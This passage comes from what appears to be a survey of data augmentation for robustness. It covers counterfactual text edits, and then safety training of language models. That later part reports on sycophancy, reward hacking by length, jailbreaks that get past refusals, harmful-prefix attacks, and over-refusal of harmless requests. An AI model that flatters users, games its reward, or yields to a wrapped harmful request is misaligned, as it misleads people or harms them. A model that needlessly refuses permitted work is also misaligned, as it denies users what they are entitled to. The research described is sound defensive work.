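In BOSS, Yuan and colleagues also found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary comments tended to have lower accuracy on adversarially altered ones. They suggest that models became more accurate on ordinary comments partly by using false cues, which the alterations remove. An augmentation that improves accuracy on an ordinary test set could therefore make a classifier worse at detecting disguised insults.

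Changing the model had a larger effect than augmentation on some of these shifts. Without training on Amazon reviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose language model, scored 74.5% on DynaSent and 68.3% on SemEval, about 27 and 18 points above fine-tuned T5. It scored 5 points below T5 on Amazon reviews. Yuan and colleagues warn that such a model may have been pretrained on the test data, in which case those datasets would not be unfamiliar text for it.

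The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still lists BOSS among the main tests for unfamiliar text. *SAFT* (2024), a fine-tuning method that updates only a small number of important parameters, consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on BOSS under distribution shift. If pretraining already provides much of the protection, changing less of the pretrained model is a sensible alternative to adding edited sentences.

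### The gains from counterfactual data

To test counterfactual edits, which are meant to reverse the label, Kaushik and colleagues trained a recurrent network on original film reviews, on edited ones, or on both:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews (%) | Accuracy on edited reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Edited | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

A network trained on the original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones, presumably because it relied partly on features the editors had not changed, such as the genre. Training on both kinds fixed this and also slightly improved accuracy on the originals. BERT was less affected by the edits even when trained only on the originals.

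For natural language inference, a network trained on only the second sentence of each pair classified 69% of the original SNLI pairs correctly. It couldn't check whether that sentence followed from the first, so it was relying on clues that people had left in their wording. When trained on original and edited pairs together, the network was hardly better than guessing, so the edits had removed most of these clues.

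These results overstate the benefit for unfamiliar text in two ways. The edited test reviews came from the same editing project as the edited training reviews, so training on both sets exposed the network to the kind of change it was tested on. Combining the two sets also doubled the number of training reviews.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) controlled for the amount of data. Adding edited sentence pairs to a small original set improved accuracy on pairs from other sources, but adding a similar number of ordinary pairs worked just as well. The improvement coincided with a greater variety of short word sequences, which ordinary pairs also provide. Edited pairs sometimes made models worse on especially difficult examples. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, paying for edited training data has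 no obvious advantage over paying for new pairs.

### Why incomplete edits can hide useful words

Suppose a training set has two film reviews, and an editor reverses each by changing only the adjective:

| Review | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A superb comedy. I never looked at my watch. | original | positive |
| A dreadful horror film. I kept looking at my watch. | original | negative |
| A dreadful comedy, though I never looked at my watch. | edited | negative |
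| A superb horror film, though I kept looking at my watch. | edited | positive |

In the two originals, the adjective, the genre and the remark about the watch all predict the label. Across all four reviews, "comedy" and "horror" each appear once with each label, so a model learns to ignore genre, as intended. But "kept looking at my watch" also appears once with each label, so the model learns to ignore it too. If a new review contains only "I kept looking at my watch", a model trained on the originals labels it negative, while one trained on all four has no basis for choosing a label. If the editor had changed the remark as well as the adjective, the model could have learned from both and still ignored the genre.

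Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this problem with a linear model. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, genuine features with mean $y\mu_r$ and false features with mean $y\mu_s$, all with noise of variance 1. The link between the false features and the label disappears at test time. An ideal edit flips the label and shifts the genuine features by $-2y\mu_r$, which moves their mean to that of the other class. A least-squares model trained on the originals and the ideal edits gives the false features a weight of zero. If editors change only some of the genuine features, the unedited ones also get a weight of zero, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from the false features.

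Let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, and let $a$ be the share of the genuine signal that editors change, $\|\mu_{r1}\|^2$, where $\mu_{r1}$ is the edited part of $\mu_r$. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from the output of the best model that ignores false features. Working this out from their assumptions gives

$$\text{error}_{\text{original}}=\frac{1}{6},\qquad \text{error}_{\text{edited}}=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

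With $a=1$ the error is zero. With $a=0.25$ it is 0.30, nearly twice as high as without any edited data. The break-even point is $a=0.5$ by these formulas, but about 0.77 by Joshi and He's own proposition. By either figure, edits that cover only a small part of what matters increase the error in this model.

They then looked for the same effect in real data. They sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edited sentence pairs by type of edit and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 original pairs. The table gives accuracy on four types of edited test pair.

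| Training data | Word replaced (%) | Words inserted (%) | Quantity changed (%) | Negation changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on word replacements or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit but lowered it on the other types shown. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on changed negations by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category, also helped a little with replaced words and insertions.

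In a similar experiment with yes-or-no questions about a passage, however, training on word replacements helped with every type of edit, including a gain of almost 10 points on changed quantities. Training on negations slightly hurt performance on two of the four other types. But Joshi and He replaced only 683 of the 9,427 training examples with edited ones, so the model still had many ordinary questions to learn from.

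In their test on new text, accuracy on MNLI also rose as they included more types of edit while keeping the training set the same size. But the edited SNLI pairs strengthened two false cues, word overlap and negation, which suggests that editors' habits can become new shortcuts.

### Rewriting by language models

Freer rewriting could supply more variety than the smallest possible edits made by people. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to rewrite film reviews with the opposite sentiment. It steers the rewriting with a version of GPT-2 adapted to reviews of the target sentiment, and it allows changes well beyond single words. Sentiment classifiers trained with these reviews generalised better to other domains than classifiers trained with minimal edits. This agrees with Joshi and He's explanation, since a freer rewrite is more likely to change several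 genuine cues at once.

Automatic checking may bring the problem back. *AutoCAD* (2022) generates edits for sentiment and natural language inference without human editors, and it can discard those that an existing classifier doesn't give the intended label. Like InstructMixup's check on edited photographs, this filter can remove correct examples that the classifier misjudges, such as an edit that changes only the remark about the watch.

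The 2025 and 2026 results on language-model edits in the previous section show how often an edit changed the correct label or a classifier's prediction. A high rate of successful edits doesn't establish that training on them improves accuracy on unfamiliar text. *NeuroCounterfactuals* does measure this, but it mainly compares its method with minimal counterfactual edits, and its language model is several generations old. It gives little indication of how much a current model's rewrites would improve on EDA, or whether they would help a classifier that is itself a large pretrained model.

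## Can augmentation make the safety training of language models hold on unfamiliar inputs?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and write responses that people prefer. They train on a limited set of prompts but rely on the results for all others, so safety training faces distribution shift too. A model might refuse a direct harmful request but comply when the same request is part of a story. The correct response is the same in both cases, just as the correct label for a photo of a dog is still "dog" when the photo is foggy.

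In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study, two GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of the time overall. Yet for about a third of the prompts they normally refused, at least one slight change that kept the meaning got past the refusal. A low failure rate can produce this result when each prompt has several variants. If a model independently has a 5% chance of failing to refuse each variant, it has a 34% chance of failing at least once across eight variants. Testing only one wording of each prompt therefore overstates how reliably a model refuses.

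### How reward models pick up false cues

Many developers use a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. To train it, they collect two answers to each prompt and record which one people preferred. A common type of reward model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and predicts that people will prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

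$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If people usually prefer the longer answer, length becomes spuriously correlated with quality. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred answers were longer, a reward model could be 80% accurate by counting words. In their own training data, about 60% of the preferred answers were longer. A language model trained to get high scores may then write longer answers that are no more useful, which is a form of reward hacking. As its answers change, they also become less like the ones the reward model learned from.

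Liu and colleagues weaken such cues by adding comparisons that use answers to other prompts. They label the comparisons by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the human preference stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that answer wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie.

Suppose one prompt asks how to boil an egg and another asks what causes tides, and people preferred the longer answer to each. The first row below is an original comparison, and the others are extra ones:

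| Prompt | Answers compared | Winner | Does the longer answer win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | long egg answer, short egg answer | long egg answer | yes |
| Eggs | short egg answer, long tides answer | short egg answer | no |
| Tides | short egg answer, long tides answer | long tides answer | yes |
| Eggs | long tides answer, short tides answer | tie | – |

The middle two rows compare the same two answers but have opposite winners. No feature of the answers alone, such as length, bold type or a stock phrase, can predict both results, so the reward model has to take the prompt into account. Counterfactual editing breaks false associations in a similar way, but here nobody has to write new text.

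For each prompt, Liu and colleagues add the answers to two other randomly chosen prompts. The resulting six answers form 15 pairs, 14 of them new. Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so the team ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million comparisons.

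### What the extra comparisons changed

They trained both reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary reward model | With extra comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Hard chat | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

The largest gain was on hard chat, where the ordinary model did little better than guessing. Accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by false cues, which might explain why reasoning accuracy didn't rise, but not why it fell. The new model also trained on more than three times as many comparisons, which could account for some of its improvement.

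They then used each reward model to train a language model. The extra comparisons shortened the language model's answers from an average of 2,416 characters to 1,723. They also raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5% to 52.5% when adjusted for length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without the adjustment. ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, reached an adjusted win rate of 48.3%, so it achieved about four fifths of the adjusted gain.

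To test a cue other than length, the team put "Sure, here is the response:" before a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the phrase to new answers at random and had each reward model pick the best ones. The model trained on extra comparisons was less likely to favour answers with the phrase, even though those comparisons were not designed to target it.

The labelling rules assume that a rejected answer is still acceptable for its own prompt, which is a weakness in safety training. If people rejected an answer because it was harmful, the rules still rank it above a harmless answer to a different prompt. The tie rule also treats good qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as politeness, as false cues. The higher safety score on RewardBench suggests that these problems did not outweigh the benefits there.

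*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found borrowed answers effective and made reward models more robust by training them on examples designed to fool them. But *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of reward hacking and still found severe failures on some kinds.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt

Language models are often sycophantic, meaning that they agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, address this by training a model on its own answers:

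1. Give the model a clean question and save its answer, including its reasoning.
2. Add a misleading cue to the question, such as the user suggesting a randomly chosen option.
3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the altered question.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the words, or tokens, of the saved answer:

$$-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},p_{\text{wrapped}}),\qquad y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid p_{\text{clean}}).$$

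Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its original version, and $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $p_{\text{wrapped}}$ are the two prompts. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) needs no correct answers, because it uses the saved answer as the label.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to resist only the bias towards suggested answers, then tested it on new tasks and eight other biases. For most biases, the table shows how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. They trained the control on questions without biasing text and the model's own answers to them.

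| Effect of the bias (percentage points) | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares mark the answers | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Prompt includes a flawed argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |
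| Average of all eight unseen biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT's protection extended well to some new biases but hardly at all to others. Chua and colleagues suggest that it didn't help with bias from the order of answers because the prompt contains no misleading text to ignore. BCT also failed to make answers more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

When the team trained with 64 slight paraphrases of the suggestion, the average effect of the unseen biases fell by 37%, compared with 20% when they used only one wording.

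Performance dropped only slightly on most tests. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, with a similar drop for the control. But on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The user's opinion, which is usually irrelevant to a factual question, was part of these tasks, so ignoring it gave the wrong answer.

### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

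A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-playing scenario, to get past a model's refusal. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to this problem by pairing the wrapped request with the refusal that the model gives to the direct one. They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the network's internal signals, $h$, instead of its answers:

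$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2.$$

The average runs over all layers $l$ and over the positions $t$ in the stretch of text that ends both prompts.

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy. With either one, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer on about 80% of questions, up from 68%. Their results on jailbreaks differed widely. The last two columns show how often the models answered harmless requests that look harmful.

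| | Jailbreaks that worked, ClearHarm (%) | Jailbreaks that worked, WildguardTest (%) | Harmless requests answered, XSTest (%) | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| with BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| with ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| with BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
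| with ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks on Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. These requests are designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding answered examples of such requests to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they left the examples out to compare the methods in isolation. Their tests also combine familiar and new jailbreaks, so the results don't show how much of the protection extends to new ones.

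### How this differs from the consistency loss for images

AugMix pulls the predictions for different versions of an image towards their average and also trains on the correct label. BCT trains without a correct label and moves only the answer to the altered prompt, bringing it closer to the saved answer. ACT is closer to image methods that train a network to produce similar internal features for different versions of an image.

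A model trained for consistency without correct labels can learn to be consistently wrong, so Irpan and colleagues used only harmful requests that the model already refused when asked directly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that consistency training can reinforce bad behaviour a model already has.

### Tests on unfamiliar prompts in 2026

BCT trains on answers saved before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages a model to memorise surface forms. In their method, OPCT, the model answers the wrapped prompt afresh at each step. Training then reduces the average of

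$$\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},p_{\text{wrapped}})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},p_{\text{clean}}).$$

If the current model gives a token a probability of 60% after the wrapped prompt, and the original gives it 6% after the clean one, the difference in log-probability is $\log 10$, or about 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The average of this difference over the model's answers is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same kind of measure that AugMix uses.

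BCT and OPCT both stopped nearly every attack when new harmful requests used a familiar style of jailbreak. Han and colleagues then trained a separate language model to attack each defended model, which is a better test of unfamiliar prompts. This attacker succeeded on 97% of requests against undefended models and on about 1% or fewer against OPCT. The paper reports conflicting success rates against BCT, with an average of 5% in the detailed results, an implied 13% in the summary and 87% in the introduction, so OPCT's advantage over BCT could be small or very large.

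Jailbreak training with BCT also reduced one model, gpt-oss-20b, to single-digit accuracy on three tests of general ability and made it refuse many more harmless requests. OPCT preserved much more of the model's general ability.

Han and colleagues also trained models to mention relevant safety facts, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for toddlers, and tested them on different subject areas. OPCT outperformed training on saved answers for two of the three models and matched it for the third. But one model's score on similar harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81 because it refused too often. In the paper's cherry-tomato example, the model gives the warning but refuses to give the recipe, although the instructions behind its training said not to refuse.

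A harder test is whether training against one kind of failure helps with another. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that BCT trained only on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. In another experiment, they added biographical facts that lead a model to adopt the identity of a harmful historical figure. They trained on facts about one figure and tested on 44, 43 of them new. BCT stopped the model from adopting any of their identities.

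Methods that compare internal signals were less reliable. When users repeatedly rejected its answers, Gemma 3 27B began to write responses that sounded distressed. BCT almost eliminated the problem, but ACT and two related methods made it worse. Those three methods also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

Safety training can also fail once a harmful answer has begun. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they forced a version of Llama 2 without safety training to begin with a refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to as little as 2%. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful answers in 42% of tests.

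Their remedy is to train on recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that breaks off the answer. Half of the time $k$ is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Ordinary instructions $x'$, with the original model's own answers $y'$, help to preserve its other behaviour. The loss is

$$0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

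The model learns to produce the refusal but not the harmful opening, which appears only as context. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat this way using just 256 harmful requests.

| Attacks that worked (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Supplying 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adding an optimised string to the prompt, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
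| Adding an optimised string to the prompt, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Changing how the model samples words, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Changing how the model samples words, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The first two attacks closely match the training examples. Protection also extended to attacks absent from training, but it was weaker against optimised strings. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, though that test doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

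BCT can serve the same purpose. When Gautam and colleagues used it to train models on harmful openings, such openings no longer made the models more likely to comply. Their methods based on internal signals gave almost no useful training signal for this problem. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model can produce a special token to discard everything it has written and start again.

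### Stock refusals as a false cue

The wording of refusals in the training data can cause over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on responses that only explain the reason for refusing with models trained on responses that put a stock refusal before the explanation. The models trained on stock refusals refused more harmless requests. A repeated neutral opening with no safety language also had this effect, so the repetition seems to matter as well as the meaning.

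With stock refusals, the words that most influenced the model were often poorly related to the content of the request. For example, if "kill" appears mostly in harmful training requests, a model may learn to refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. With explanations alone, the influential words were meaningful in over 97% of cases. Recovery examples usually switch to a stock refusal too, so they may carry the same risk. Replacing that refusal with a specific explanation would be easy to test.
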